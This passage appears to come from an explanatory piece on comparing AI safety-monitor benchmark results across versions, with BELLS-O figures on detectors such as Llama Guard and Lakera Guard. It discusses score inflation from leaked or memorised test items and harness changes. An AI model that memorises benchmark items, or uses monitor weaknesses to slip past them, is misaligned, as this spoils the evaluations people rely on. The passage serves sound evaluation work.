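The old monitor caught 80% of the common items, which corresponds to ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. On the new items it would therefore have 1.39 − 1.81 = −0.42, or a detection rate of about 40%. The current monitor's 57% would be a clear improvement, even though its overall score is lower than the old one's. (The estimate treats all items within each group as equally hard and gives them a discrimination of 1.)

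A leak could produce the same figures, because a monitor that had memorised the common items would also do better on them. The tester can check for this by running the old monitor on the new items. If it catches about 40% of them, the current monitor has really improved. If it catches about 57%, the improvement is limited to the common items, and a leak is likely.

This check requires a working copy of the old monitor, which a tester may no longer have. By the time Waibl and colleagues repeated their content tests, xAI had withdrawn Grok 4.1 Fast. Open models make more reliable references because testers can store them.

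The repeated BELLS-O tests show linking in practice, with researchers comparing the results with a run on much the same items about six months earlier. Of the 22 systems with results from both runs, 17 scored within two percentage points of their earlier result on harmful requests. ThinkGuard gained nine points, mainly because the researchers had changed how their software interpreted its answers. ShieldGemma lost 6.5 points because the researchers had fixed its temperature at zero. Both are open models that the researchers ran themselves, so these changes came from the test procedure, not the detectors.

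Other changes came from the providers. Lakera Guard's detection rate on harmful responses rose by 7.8 points, and its false alarm rate on requests rose from 16% to 20%, most likely because its vendor had updated it. GPT-5.2's detection rate on harmful requests fell by 4.3 points, and the researchers couldn't identify the reason. They warn that a provider may change how it runs a model without changing the model's name.

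The test procedure can greatly affect scores. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard software and 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. A tester who changes the items and the software at the same time therefore needs to run the common items with both the old and the new software.

If no items are marked as common to two versions of a benchmark, detectors tested on both can still link them, though less reliably. Averaged over categories, Llama Guard 4 12B caught about 63% of direct harmful prompts in the 2025 BELLS study, and it caught 70% of the harmful requests in BELLS-O. It is a fixed open model, so if both studies ran it in the same way, the newer prompts were somewhat easier for it. One reason may be that BELLS-O dropped the 2025 category "expert advice", in which GPT-4 had caught only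 30% of the harmful prompts. Lakera Guard's detection rate rose much more, from 67% to 90%, so easier prompts probably don't explain its whole gain. Its false alarm rate also doubled, from 10% to 20%, although on different benign prompts, so it may have become more likely to flag prompts in general.
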